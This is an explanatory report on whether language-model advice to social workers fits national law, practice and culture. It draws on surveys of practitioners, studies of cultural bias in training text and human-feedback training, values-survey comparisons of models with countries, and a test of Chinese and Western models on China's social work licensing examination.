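# Language-model advice in social work and its fit with national practice, law and culture

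## Language models as advisers to social workers, and why practice differs between countries

Social workers help people, families and communities deal with problems such as illness, poverty, violence and the care of dependants. Some now ask large language models (LLMs), of which ChatGPT is the best known, about their cases. These systems are trained on large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. A worker may ask how to assess a family or which method to try next. The answer can agree with the textbooks and still be wrong for the country where the worker practises, because laws, services, professional training and family expectations vary between countries.

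### One carer, two plans

In an invented case, a 48-year-old woman has cared for her father since his stroke three years ago. She sleeps badly, has cut her working hours and has begun to shout at him. Two brothers live an hour away and occasionally send money. Her social worker describes the situation to an LLM, leaving out the names, and asks what to do.

In one defensible plan, the worker treats the daughter's exhaustion as a matter of limits that an adult may set for herself. The worker helps her decide which tasks she will keep and which she will stop, rehearses with her how to tell her father and brothers, and arranges a home help for some mornings. In another defensible plan, the worker sees the exhaustion as the result of an unfair division of a duty that the whole family holds. The worker then brings together the father, the brothers and perhaps an uncle whose opinion counts, and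 gets them to agree who will cover the nights, who will pay, and when the daughter will rest.

The rehearsed conversation, the family meeting and the application for a home help are all interventions, which are things a social worker does with or for a client to change a situation. An intervention model is a named method with its own theory and steps. Examples are cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on the links between thoughts, feelings and actions, and task-centred work, in which worker and client pick a few problems and agree on tasks and deadlines. Both are Western-style frameworks, meaning that they developed mainly in North America or Western Europe, though the countries in those regions also differ a good deal from one another.

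A mismatch is advice that professional theory can defend but that conflicts with national practice or lacks cultural fit. National practice covers the methods, laws, institutions and professional standards that govern social work in a country. Cultural fit is how well advice suits what the client, family and community expect of relationships, authority and help. The plan built on boundaries becomes a mismatch if no home-help service is within reach, if the law makes adult children responsible for a parent's care, or if the daughter would rather exhaust herself than let the neighbours see her limit the care she gives. The family meeting could also be a mismatch, because confidentiality rules may bar the worker from contacting the brothers without the daughter's consent, and some families would see a stranger leading the discussion as an intrusion. A family's nationality does not determine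 which plan suits it, since many American families would want the meeting and many Chinese daughters would want the mornings off.

### What counts as advice

*MedSWFlow* (2026), an open-source procedure for drafting hospital social work plans with an LLM, divides the job into case assessment, problem analysis, goal setting, intervention planning, risk anticipation and planned evaluation of effects. A worker can ask for advice on any of these steps. The carer's two plans already differ at problem analysis, where the problem is either that she has set too few limits or that she has too few helpers, and most of the later steps follow from that choice.

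Much of the AI in social work offices drafts notes, reads files or estimates risk rather than giving advice. Iriss, a Scottish organisation that supports social services, describes Magic Notes, a platform that records a conversation, transcribes it and drafts the case note. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and data, warned of a "great risk" of inaccurate information entering care records. LLMs can also be used to read existing files. In work with a large Canadian child welfare agency, *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) found that LLMs could help caseworkers trace themes through a case, but could not correctly identify the notes relevant to a family's goals, especially as cases grew complex. Statistical risk tools, which are older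 than LLMs, use recorded facts to calculate how likely an outcome such as reoffending is, but a social worker cannot use them to talk through what to do next.

Note-taking and advice overlap a little. Magic Notes also drafts action points, which are small pieces of advice. A clearer example is Iriss's exploratory study, in which 16 Scottish justice social workers tried ChatGPT on a fictional case and valued it for new ideas and alternative views.

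Developers first train an LLM on a huge collection of books and websites until it predicts well which words come next. They then train it further on specialised material and on people's judgements of its responses. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026) explains this sequence in comic strips for mental health workers and clients. Given a question, the model writes its reply piece by piece, each a likely continuation of the question and the text so far. This procedure does not by itself establish which country's rules apply to the carer, unless the question or an attached document supplies them.

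### How many social workers ask

Enough research on the subject now exists for a scoping review, a study that maps a body of literature. The journal *Research on Social Work Practice* published *The Adoption of Generative AI by Social Workers in Practice* (2026) on 29 July, with an abstract that places the profession at a crossroads between technology and professional values. For numbers, the fullest source is a survey from the University of Texas at Austin. Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice*, collected answers from 1,179 social workers in the United States between October 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 63.5% had used AI in their current role, and 44.7% named ChatGPT or another OpenAI product. They used it mostly for paperwork:

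| Use of AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Correspondence and reporting | 32.5% |
| Clinical documentation | 29.1% |
| Virtual assistants for administrative tasks | 15.4% |
| Generating new client interventions | 12.0% |
| Data analysis and reporting | 11.7% |
| Researching effective practices | 11.6% |
| Assessing client mental health | 4.7% |
| Predicting risk | 4.2% |

The survey had no category called advice. The closest were generating interventions and researching effective practices, and respondents could choose both. The share of the sample that sought advice in this sense is therefore between about 12%, if the same people chose both, and 23.6%, if no one did. Borah and colleagues do not state the base of their percentages, but the counts they print elsewhere are consistent with a base of all 1,179 respondents, including those who never use AI. Among AI users alone, the range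 is roughly 19% to 37%. These are shares of people, so a worker who asked once counts the same as one who asks every morning. The true figure could be higher, because 355 respondents also described other uses in their own words, and the most common included brainstorming and looking up evidence-based interventions.

The survey's respondents were volunteers whom the researchers recruited through the National Association of Social Workers and two federal departments, Veterans Affairs and Defense, so the sample probably overrepresents military and federal staff. All the respondents worked in one country, so the survey cannot show whether AI tools fit practice better in some countries than in others. But 36.9% wanted AI systems that adapt to different social work contexts, and 13.0% had trouble adapting tools to the needs of particular clients, which hints that general tools fit unevenly even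 within that country.

A smaller American survey had similar results on advice. University at Buffalo's *UB study looks at the current state of ethically balancing AI* (2026) describes answers from 103 social workers with advanced degrees, some of whom found that AI helped them generate new ideas. The vast majority said their employer offered little guidance on using it.

### Why practice differs

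The worker must follow the law whatever the theory recommends. The law determines whom she may contact about the carer, what she must report and who can decide for a father who can no longer decide for himself. Even the profession's shared ethics can conflict with national law. In June 2026 the International Federation of Social Workers (IFSW) voted to review its global ethical principles. IFSW's *Draft Minutes General Meeting* (2026) give as one reason that the clause on peace and non-violence had left members unsure where professional ethics end and duties under national law, such as compulsory military service, begin.

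The state's role in social work, like the statutes, varies between countries. When IFSW was rewriting its definition of the profession in 2012, a Latin American draft described social work as taking place within people's relations with one another and with the state. Vishanthie Sewpaul of South Africa, who wrote the next draft on behalf of the schools of social work, left out the state because that relationship differed too much between countries for a global definition. IFSW's 2012 review presents the drafts side by side. It also records that social workers from Latin America, Africa and Asia had objected that the existing definition did not reflect their practice; participants at a regional meeting said, "We need African life in the definition".

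A social worker's plan can include only the services that are available, and these differ between countries. Midgley (2025), in *Celebrating a century of international social work*, mentions outreach to street children in Latin American cities, rural development projects in Africa, community programmes for young people in Europe and social work in Asian childcare centres. If an LLM recommends respite care for the carer's father and the district has none, the social worker cannot act on the advice.

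Practice also differs because people expect different things of kin. Ibrahima, in a chapter of Nikku's *Global Social Work* (2020), describes African societies before colonial rule in which people got most of their social support through kinship and mutual obligation, and argues that colonial capitalism broke down much of this system. This history explains why a plan built around the individual can look odd to people who have never regarded care as an individual's affair. But it is a generalisation about a whole continent's past, and a worker cannot infer from it what one family in Nairobi or Addis Ababa wants today.

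Social work in China differs sharply from social work in the United States. American academics brought social work teaching to China in the 1920s. The government ended it as a university subject in 1952, saying it suited capitalist societies, and made the Ministry of Civil Affairs the sole provider of care, working through state factories and work units. Social work returned in the 1980s because the ministry wanted trained staff. Yuen-Tsang and Ip, in *Indigenising Social Work Education*, count four academic programmes in 1998 and 200 by 2006. In 2003 the ministry introduced policies requiring social workers to pass a national accreditation examination before they could practise. Officials wanted the profession to help solve the problems of rapid economic change and keep society stable, but they worried that a Western version might weaken the bureaucracy's control over welfare. This account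 ends around 2009, so it does not show how Chinese agencies work now.

American social work tends to be clinical. In the Texas survey, 56.7% of respondents described themselves as clinical social workers or psychotherapists, and 256 of the 1,179 (about 22%) were self-employed, mostly in private practice. Midgley notes that private psychotherapy has drawn many social workers in the United States but few in most other countries. The setting affects what advice a worker can use. A therapist in private practice has the daughter as her client and no standing with the brothers, so work on personal boundaries is a practical option. A worker in a public agency may have more access to the family and to local officials, but may also have to answer to more people.

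### The quarrel over exported methods

Social workers were debating whether methods from one country suit another long before they could ask a language model for advice. After the Second World War the profession spread fast through newly independent countries, and Midgley recalls that most people assumed these countries should copy Western knowledge and skills. New schools adopted curricula that turned out not to suit them. In 1981 Midgley called this "professional imperialism" and argued for indigenisation, which means building methods from local knowledge and conditions. Drucker (1993), in *The Social Work Profession in Asia*, was still asking why American values had such influence on social work in Asian countries.

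Yuen-Tsang and Ip studied mainland Chinese students who took a master's degree in Hong Kong and tried the imported methods in practice. They used 56 feedback surveys from 2001 to 2005 and six interviews with doctoral graduates and candidates. Hardly anyone worried about cultural relevance in class, but doubts began in the field, where one student concluded that "Western-inspired intervention strategies just would not work" with the people she met. Another graduate worked in a school with 12- to 16-year-olds whom the staff considered repeat offenders. She wanted to show the pupils trust and care, as the literature from Hong Kong and the West suggested, but the school favoured discipline and few colleagues would back her.

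In the second story, her approach did not fit the institution, but that does not mean the institution was right about the children. The study also covers only one programme and relies on graduates' accounts of their difficulties, without measuring how clients fared.

Huang and Zhang gave the bluntest reply to Midgley's side in 2008. By Midgley's account, they argued that social workers everywhere gain from international transfers and can adapt what they import, and that cultures are dynamic and readily absorb new ideas. A later round of the exchange, *Further discussion of indigenization in social work*, criticised the emphasis on culture and even suggested that indigenisation is likely to harm social work. Others doubt that the two positions are incompatible. *Importing Western values versus indigenization* cites activists in Hong Kong who fought for the city's ethnic minorities using the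 universal language of human rights, which the article describes as a Western import. Zhao, Tan and Tsang (2023), in *Indigenization and authentization of epistemology in China's social work*, start from Confucianism, Taoism and Chinese Buddhism and then ask how practice can develop beyond them.

Midgley himself now expects a blend, and hopes that richer countries will also adopt methods from the Global South. Hong Kong and Taiwan both built their own social work education by reworking Western material, which lends considerable support to Huang and Zhang's argument. But their argument depends on someone doing the reworking, such as a teacher who rewrites the cases or an agency that drops the steps it cannot carry out. When an LLM produces a finished plan in seconds, the worker who asked for it has to do this, and may be new to the job and short of time.

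IFSW's *Global Definition of Social Work*, the profession's common text, takes a position in this dispute. The definition, which the federation and the international association of schools approved in July 2014, calls the profession "underpinned by theories of social work, social sciences, humanities and indigenous knowledges". The official commentary blames colonialism for giving value to Western theories alone. Countries and regions may expand on the definition as long as they do not interfere with its meaning. The commentary ties "indigenous" to peoples with ancestral territories and institutions of their own, but "indigenisation" in the wider dispute covers any locally grounded method, including one that draws on Confucian thought. The June 2026 minutes record no change to the definition, though IFSW's Ethics Commission is preparing guidance on AI.

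### Three kinds of fit

Advice on a case has to fit the intervention model, the law and cultural expectations, and it can fit one but not another. It fits the intervention model if it follows the theory and steps of the method that the worker knows and the agency supports. If the agency does task-centred work, an open-ended exploration of the daughter's childhood does not fit the model, however humane it is. Advice fits the law if the worker may lawfully do what it proposes and the services and entitlements it relies on exist in that jurisdiction. It fits cultural expectations if the daughter, her father and the people around them would recognise the plan as a decent way to behave.

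Cultural expectations and professional duty can conflict. Yuen-Tsang and Ip describe a social worker named He, who grew up in mainland China and took a post in a poor district of Hong Kong. One evening she heard a child crying and a father scolding, and through the window she saw a feather duster, which is commonly used to beat children. She had been brought up to believe that physical punishment has its uses, but her training and the local culture required her to act. Her supervisor asked her to report the father to the police, but she hesitated, unsure whether the case was serious enough. According to the commentary on the IFSW definition, respect for diversity and doing no harm can conflict in this way, and social workers should understand a tradition well enough to challenge it when it violates someone's basic rights.

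## How a model comes to favour some countries' assumptions

A social worker who describes the exhausted carer to an LLM may not name the country, because she takes it for granted. The reply will still rest on assumptions about what a daughter owes her father and who can help her. Those assumptions come from the model's training, first from the text it learned to predict and then from people's ratings of its answers.

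### The text a model learns from

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's collection of more than 300 billion web pages that grows by three to five billion a month, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains. They filter out duplicates and unwanted pages and add other collections. English makes up roughly 50–60% of web content but can make up much more of the training text. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, put it at about 93% for GPT-3 and about 90% for Llama 2 and Claude 2, which date from 2020 to 2023. Few developers publish the mix of languages in their training text, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates it for open models by having each one generate 100,000 passages and identifying their languages.

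Within English, American text dominates. Nayeem and Rafiei counted 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour", in six collections of training text. American forms were more common in all six, making up 73% to 87% of the spelling variants. Spelling is only a rough guide to content. An American page on elder care will tend to mention American programmes and professions, but a page in American spelling may also come from Manila, and the count does not measure the assumptions in either page about a daughter's duties.

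Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, tested whether models represent a country's values better when its language has more text online. They took 94 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll on religion, family, politics and morality. Two OpenAI models answered them as citizens of different countries, in 21 pairings of country and language. An answer counted as an error if it missed the national average by half or more. The share of the world's websites in a language accounted for 72% of the variation in accuracy for GPT-4-turbo and 44% for GPT-4o. Error rates in the languages scarcest online were more than five times those in the most common ones. These results show a correlation across a small number of pairings, and the researchers had excluded Mandarin, which had an unusually high error rate.

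Some kinds of social work writing are much easier to find online than others. Governments publish their laws, and europa.eu, the European Union's official site, is among the most frequent domains in Common Crawl. Publishers sell textbooks that set out methods step by step. Case records are confidential and kept in agencies' databases or filing cabinets, and Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login. Supervision is mostly spoken, and few people write it down. The story of the Hong Kong social worker who hesitated to report the father with the feather duster is in print only because researchers wrote it up.

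A model can therefore learn what a statute requires and what task-centred work prescribes without having seen much of how workers in one district combine them. It may have learned nothing about how long people wait for a home help, or which relative to telephone first. This conclusion is an inference from confidentiality and from how the crawl works, because none of these studies counted the social work documents in a training set. If it is right, the gap exists for every country but matters most where little else about local practice has been published.

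### What the raters reward

After this first stage, a model tends to reproduce the patterns in its training text, including harmful ones. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several answers to the same question. The developers train a second program to predict those rankings as a score, then adjust the LLM until its answers score higher. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes this procedure and notes that some other methods skip the second program but still train on human preferences.

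Suppose that seven of ten raters prefer the plan in which the carer sets limits and three prefer the family meeting. The three may be right about the families they know, but the scoring program gives each answer a single score, and training pushes the LLM towards the plan with limits. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), which is about Malaysia, argues that recruiting diverse raters is not enough if their disagreement is reduced to one number. It also cites research from 2024 in which models gave answers closer to English-speaking cultures even when people wrote in other languages, a tendency that RLHF could increase. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that a ranking also does not record how strongly a rater felt, or whether she was expressing her own taste or her idea of the public good.

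The data for this later training also lean American. Nayeem and Rafiei found that 81% of the variants in public datasets of preferences, reward scores and safety judgements were American.

The finished models give advice in a distinctive style. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared what LLMs and an online community told people with relationship problems. The models used phrases of sympathy and validation at more than 100 times the community's rate. Where the community told people that they could leave, a model suggested "an open conversation about boundaries" and couples counselling. This vocabulary is close to that of the plan in which the carer sets limits. The comparison does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the original text, or show which advice is better.

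### When the question names no country

When a question does not name a country, the model relies on whatever assumptions its training has made most likely. This is easy to see in spelling. Nayeem and Rafiei found that models mostly write American English when the prompt just asks for English, and sometimes do so even when it asks for British English.

Writing to a model in the local language does little to bring its answers closer to local people's values. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in seven languages. They measured the gap between each model's answers and people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. In English the gaps were between 0.31 and 0.36. Switching to the respondents' own language narrowed the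 gap by 0.012 for Gemini and widened it for the other three, by up to 0.034. A social worker in Cairo who writes in Arabic therefore cannot assume that the model's advice will reflect Egyptian values.

### Measuring a model's values

To measure these defaults, researchers give a model a survey that people in many countries have already answered. They ask each question repeatedly, average the answers, score them in the same way as the human ones and calculate the distance to each national average. The numbers in this example are invented:

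| | A child should obey (1–10) | Divorce is acceptable (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Country A | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Country B | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The straight-line distance from the model's default answers to Country A's answers is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0, and to Country B's it is √(3² + 4²) = 5.0, so the model's answers are more like Country A's. Some researchers add up the differences instead, which gives 1.4 and 7.0. Neither method tests what information the model contains about Country B, because nobody asked it to answer for that country.

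Many studies combine answers to ten World Values Survey questions into a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, gender equality and participation.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed OpenAI's models on this map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023). The final version of their study covers 107 countries and territories and five older models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (May 2024). All five resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. The models consistently leaned towards self-expression but varied widely along the other axis. GPT-3.5-turbo, the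 first of the five to go through RLHF, was much more secular than GPT-3, and Tao and colleagues suspected that the raters contributed to the change. They suggested that English prompts, skewed training text or the values of developers in the United States might explain the lean towards self-expression, but could not tell which did.

In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (December 2025), Luther and Brown used a different questionnaire, whose 24 questions score six dimensions, including individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. They ran it 50 times on each of eight models, then added up the differences between each model's scores and the real scores of each of six countries: China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. When the prompt named no country, five models came closest to the United States: DeepSeek-V3.1 (52 points away), GPT-5 (87), DeepSeek-V3 (97), GPT-4.1 (108) and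 Claude Opus 4 (114). GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six.

GPT-4 was nearest to Australia, Iceland and New Zealand on Tao and colleagues' map, but in Luther and Brown's test it resembled every one of the six countries except the United States. The nearest country evidently depends on the questionnaire and on which countries are compared; Luther and Brown did not include Finland, for instance. Average answers to ten of their 24 questions also barely varied between models and countries, so one or two questions largely determine the score on each dimension.

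Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' survey on 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open ones. Two models refused some questions and could not be placed on the map. The other ten landed in its self-expression half, but their exact positions were unreliable. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in Tao and colleagues' study. In 49 of 117 pairings of model and question, answers varied more with rewording and repeated sampling than they did between models.

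Nguyen and Ahmad also doubt that training text explains the whole pattern, because three Qwen models trained on a large amount of Chinese text still fell on the self-expression side. But Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, which may have affected the answers.

The newest measurement, from September 2026, is in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), which compared GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash with 40 countries on a map with smaller units. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position. A fixed guess at the centre of the map would have been more accurate, because countries lie on average only 0.40 units from it. This shows that the default suits most countries badly, but it does not show that the default is American.

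Naming the country cut the error to between 0.15 and 0.24. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries with the largest remaining errors, and Daryani and colleagues note that most of these have plenty of text online. The answers were also out of date: on average, they best matched surveys from 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7 years (Claude) older than the latest one. This matters where expectations of daughters are changing fast.

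### Where "American" is too simple

Models also misdescribe Americans. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) starts from a study in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans said they would express emotions that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt, more strongly than emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger. European Americans did the opposite.

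Bhattacharyya and colleagues then had six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, answer as people from the United States, Mexico or Chile. They collected 164,160 answers, 190 for each combination of model, persona, situation and emotion. All six models portrayed European Americans as expressing the connecting emotions more strongly than Latin Americans, the reverse of what people had reported. Three also portrayed European Americans as more expressive overall, which was also wrong. The models' answers clustered on a few ratings, while people's varied widely. One possible explanation is that training models to be warm and agreeable affects how they answer as any nationality, but the experiment did not test this.

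People who have used chatbots for support describe the advice as Western more often than as American. For *The Typing Cure* (2024), Song, Pendse and colleagues interviewed 21 people from several continents who had turned to chatbots for their mental health. A young man in South Korea found ChatGPT helpful but "like chatting with a person in California". A woman in India said that the chatbot misunderstood how her family worked and that its recommendations would have failed there. A Nigerian man complained of "conventional European things, such as go to therapists", although people around him have few therapists and would first tell him to pray.

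The cultural distance could also help. A bisexual woman in South Korea, whose parents made hostile remarks about LGBTQ people, found ChatGPT more accepting and attributed this to its American context. Unlike the surveys, the interviews concern actual advice. However, the interviewees were users rather than social workers, they used chatbots from 2024 or earlier, and 21 interviews cannot show how common such experiences are.

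### From survey answers to case advice

Tao and colleagues caution that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in everyday use. A model could answer a values survey like an American and still advise a carer well, because her social worker's description may mention brothers, an uncle and neighbours, and such details can shape the reply more than the model's default assumptions. Another model could reproduce a country's average survey answers and still recommend that the carer set boundaries and see a therapist.

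Several studies have compared the values a model states with the actions it chooses. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini's stated values mostly matched its actions across 12 countries. Two of the exceptions were independence and choosing one's own goals, both of which matter when a daughter decides how much care to give. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a limited match in ten models, and a similarly limited one in 47 people.

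*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) turned survey topics into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law. Three small open models chose more secular and self-expressive options in the dilemmas than when they answered the survey directly, so the survey understated how far these models lean that way. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), models choosing among several legitimate options tended to pick those typical of Nordic and Germanic countries, although all the prompts were in English.

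Models therefore still favour some countries' assumptions when they choose between actions, but survey scores are a poor guide to how strongly. Most of these dilemmas, too, are multiple-choice, while a social worker reads several paragraphs of free text. *GYROval* (2026) reports that studies disagree on whether the two formats give the same results.

The audit *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) uses prompts much closer to social work. In one, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad, but the parents are ageing, the younger siblings cannot manage alone and the community says staying is a duty. The prompt names no country but states the family's expectations. Reviewers can judge whether a reply gives that duty serious weight, which they cannot tell from a distance on a map.

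### What a national average leaves out

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, object to how such tests define culture. They argue that researchers substitute nationality or a set of survey values for culture and never explain why matching these should count as success. They borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who pointed out that a wink and a twitch are the same movement with different meanings. The carer's "I can manage" might likewise be a plain statement or a hint that somebody should offer help. Orlowski and colleagues want models to produce "thick outputs", answers that take such meanings into account, and want people from the culture concerned to help evaluate them. They also argue that cultural alignment is a property of a particular exchange, so no score can show that a model fits a country.

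Averages also hide disagreement within a country. In the invented survey, Country B would score 4 for divorce if everyone answered 4, or if half the people answered 1 and half answered 7. A model that answers 4 gets a perfect score in both cases, but in the second its answer matches nobody's. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) similarly criticises published tests for comparing group averages, which does not show whether a model reduces everyone in the group to one type.

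The surveys are still useful despite this criticism. When ten models from several countries all fall in the same half of the map, that is reasonable evidence of a shared lean, and developers can check whether it shrinks in later versions. But if a model is close to India's average on the map, that gives a social worker in India little reason to expect its advice to suit the daughter she is trying to help.

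## Chinese and Western models on China's social work examination

Unlike values surveys, licensing examinations test whether a model knows social work. They cover a country's welfare law and the methods its social workers use, and every question has an official answer. Researchers have given LLMs such examinations in the United States and in China. The Chinese test compared Chinese and Western models on the same questions, so it comes closest to measuring whether a model knows how social workers practise outside the West.

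### Earlier tests on the American examination

The Association of Social Work Boards (ASWB) sets the licensing examinations for American social workers. Victor, Kubiak and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Move Beyond the ASWB Licensing Exams*, gave ChatGPT the association's own practice questions. It scored 76% at bachelor's level, 80% at master's level and 64% on the clinical examination. According to CLEAR's *Researchers examine social work exam with AI*, a notice from an association of licensing regulators, the researchers judged some of ChatGPT's answers that did not match the official ones to be "safer and more ethical". They also found that some official answers relied on outdated concepts with little evidence behind them.

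In *Construct-Irrelevant Variance on the ASWB Clinical Social Work Licensing Exam*, Victor, McNally and colleagues (2024) hid the text of 50 clinical questions and showed ChatGPT only the four options for each. It still picked the official answer 73.3% of the time, averaged over three rounds, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The wording of the options evidently reveals a lot about the answer, so a high score on this examination partly measures how well a model recognises the way examiners write.

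These results apply to an old exam format. According to ASWB's *2026 changes to the Social Work Licensing Exams*, the exams have had fewer questions since 3 August 2026, with more three-option questions and more that require candidates to apply their knowledge.

### How the Chinese test worked

Qi, Perron and colleagues (2024) applied this method in China in *AI and Cultural Context*. Two of them, Perron and Victor, had also worked on both American tests.

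China's examination has assistant, intermediate and advanced levels, and candidates do not need a degree in social work. The intermediate level has three papers, covering law and policy, applied knowledge, and case scenarios. Qi and colleagues took the 2023 law and applied papers, with 80 questions each, from a published study guide. They left out the scenario paper because it would have needed a different research method. That paper is the closest to what a social worker asks of a model, so the study measures whether models can recognise an official answer, not whether they can write good advice.

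One of the law questions asks who may witness a will: a person with limited legal capacity, a beneficiary, a creditor of the man making the will, or his doctor, who has no stake in it. The Civil Code gives the answer. The applied questions describe clients and ask what the social worker should do.

Each paper has 60 questions with one right answer out of four, worth 1 point each. The other 20 have two to four right answers out of five and are worth up to 2 points each. A candidate who finds all the right options earns 2 points. One who gives only right options but misses some earns half a point for each, and a single wrong option reduces the score to zero. If A, C and E are right, the scores are:

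| Answer given | Points |
|---|---|
| A, C and E | 2 |
| A and C | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A, C, D and E | 0 |

These rules reward caution. Suppose a candidate is certain that A and C are right and that B and D are wrong, but thinks E has probability p of being right. Including E earns 2p points on average. Leaving it out earns 1 point if E is right and 2 if it is wrong, or 2 − p on average. She should therefore include E only if p is above two-thirds. The researchers' prompt also encouraged caution by telling the models to keep only the options they were most certain about. A model's score on these questions therefore depends on its caution as well as its knowledge.

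Each paper is marked out of 100, and the pass mark is 60. Qi and colleagues tested eight models on both papers. The Chinese models were Baidu's Ernie-4.0, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-2.5 and Moonshot-v1. The Western ones were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, ChatGPT-4o and the French model Mistral-Large. The researchers asked the questions in Chinese and set the models' randomness to zero to keep the answers consistent. They required each model to give its answer, a reason of about 150 words and a confidence rating from 0 to 100.

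The researchers ran the test under three conditions. In the first, which produced the main results, the model had to answer every question. In the second, it could skip questions it was unsure about. In the third, it saw only the answer options, as in the American test.

The prompt told each model that it was an expert on mainland China's social policy and social work and was sitting the national examination. This is cultural prompting, which means telling a model which country or culture to answer for. A social worker who only describes the exhausted carer gives the model no such instruction. In the values test by Daryani and colleagues, naming the country cut the models' errors by more than half, so the examination scores probably overstate how well the models do in everyday use.

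### Chinese models led on law but not on practice

Seven of the eight models passed both papers. DeepSeek passed law but scored 59.5 in applied knowledge, half a point below the pass mark.

On the law paper, the median score was 77.0 for the Chinese models and 70.3 for the Western ones, but the Chinese lead came from two companies' models. Ernie scored 84.0 and Qwen 83.0, at least ten points ahead of every other model. Each group had four models, so the median is the average of the middle two scores, and the Chinese score below Qwen's must have been 71.0. Claude scored 73.0, higher than both of the other Chinese models, one of which, Moonshot, scored lower than most of the Western models.

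The Chinese models' lead disappeared on the applied paper. The Western median was 67.0 and the Chinese median 65.5, a difference of less than one multiple-answer question is worth. Mistral rose from last place on law, with 62.0, to first place, with 71.0. Ernie scored 66.0, 18 points lower than on law.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the Chinese models' training text contains plenty of official documents and fewer detailed case studies. They did not examine any training text, but the explanation is plausible because case records are confidential.

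All eight models did worse on the applied paper when a question had several right answers. Most earned 65–75% of the available points on single-answer questions and 50–60% on multiple-answer ones. On law, Ernie and Qwen dropped from above 85% to the mid-70s, while Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini did slightly better on the multiple-answer questions. The harsh scoring explains some of the drop, but the drop still matters because real cases usually call for several actions at once. The carer's social worker, for example, would want to know about the respite care as well as the family meeting.

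### Skipping and guessing

The eight models skipped only 15 times in 1,280 opportunities when Qi and colleagues let them skip questions. ChatGPT and Mistral each skipped five of the 160 questions, Qwen and Moonshot two each, and Ernie one. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini answered everything. Judging by the paper's percentages, about 415 of the models' answers in that round were not fully right. A social worker could not have relied on any of these models to decline questions it could not answer correctly. The paper reports no results from the confidence ratings, which might have given a finer measure of the models' uncertainty.

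This round also showed that the ranking on applied knowledge means little. Ernie rose from fourth place to first, and Mistral fell from first to joint last. This may be partly because the researchers ranked the models by points in the first round and by the share of fully correct answers in the second. But all eight scores are so close that a few questions can reorder them.

When shown only the answer options, Claude and Qwen scored highest, each answering 60 of the 160 questions correctly (37.5%). Random guessing would average 19.9%, or about 32 questions, and would nearly always fall between 13.8% and 26.3%. The correct answers were therefore much harder to identify from the Chinese options alone than from the American ones, which makes the main scores more believable.

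All eight models still scored outside the range expected from guessing. Some answer options may contain clues, or the models may have seen the questions during training. Qi and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen the questions, because the 2023 examination dates from about when their training text ended and many examination questions circulate online. If the models had memorised some answers, their scores would overstate what they know about Chinese social work.

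### Good reasons for wrong answers

Qi and colleagues checked how often the models chose the official answer through bad reasoning or missed it despite good reasoning. They asked bilingual social workers from mainland China, each with at least master's-level training in the field, to read the models' explanations. The reviewers accepted reasoning as valid if it matched the study guide or followed other sound professional logic.

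They read a random 30 of each model's right answers and found valid reasoning in 224 of the 240. In the other 16, the model had picked the right option for a bad reason. They then read all the wrong answers:

| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie | 40 | 18 (45.0%) |
| Qwen | 38 | 13 (34.2%) |
| DeepSeek | 57 | 18 (31.6%) |
| Moonshot | 61 | 10 (16.4%) |
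| Claude | 55 | 20 (36.4%) |
| Gemini | 56 | 21 (37.5%) |
| ChatGPT | 57 | 16 (28.1%) |
| Mistral | 63 | 19 (30.2%) |

The rows add up to 427 wrong answers, of which 135 (31.6%) had valid reasoning. The paper's text gives the total as 414 and does not explain the difference, but using that figure would only raise the share to 32.6%.

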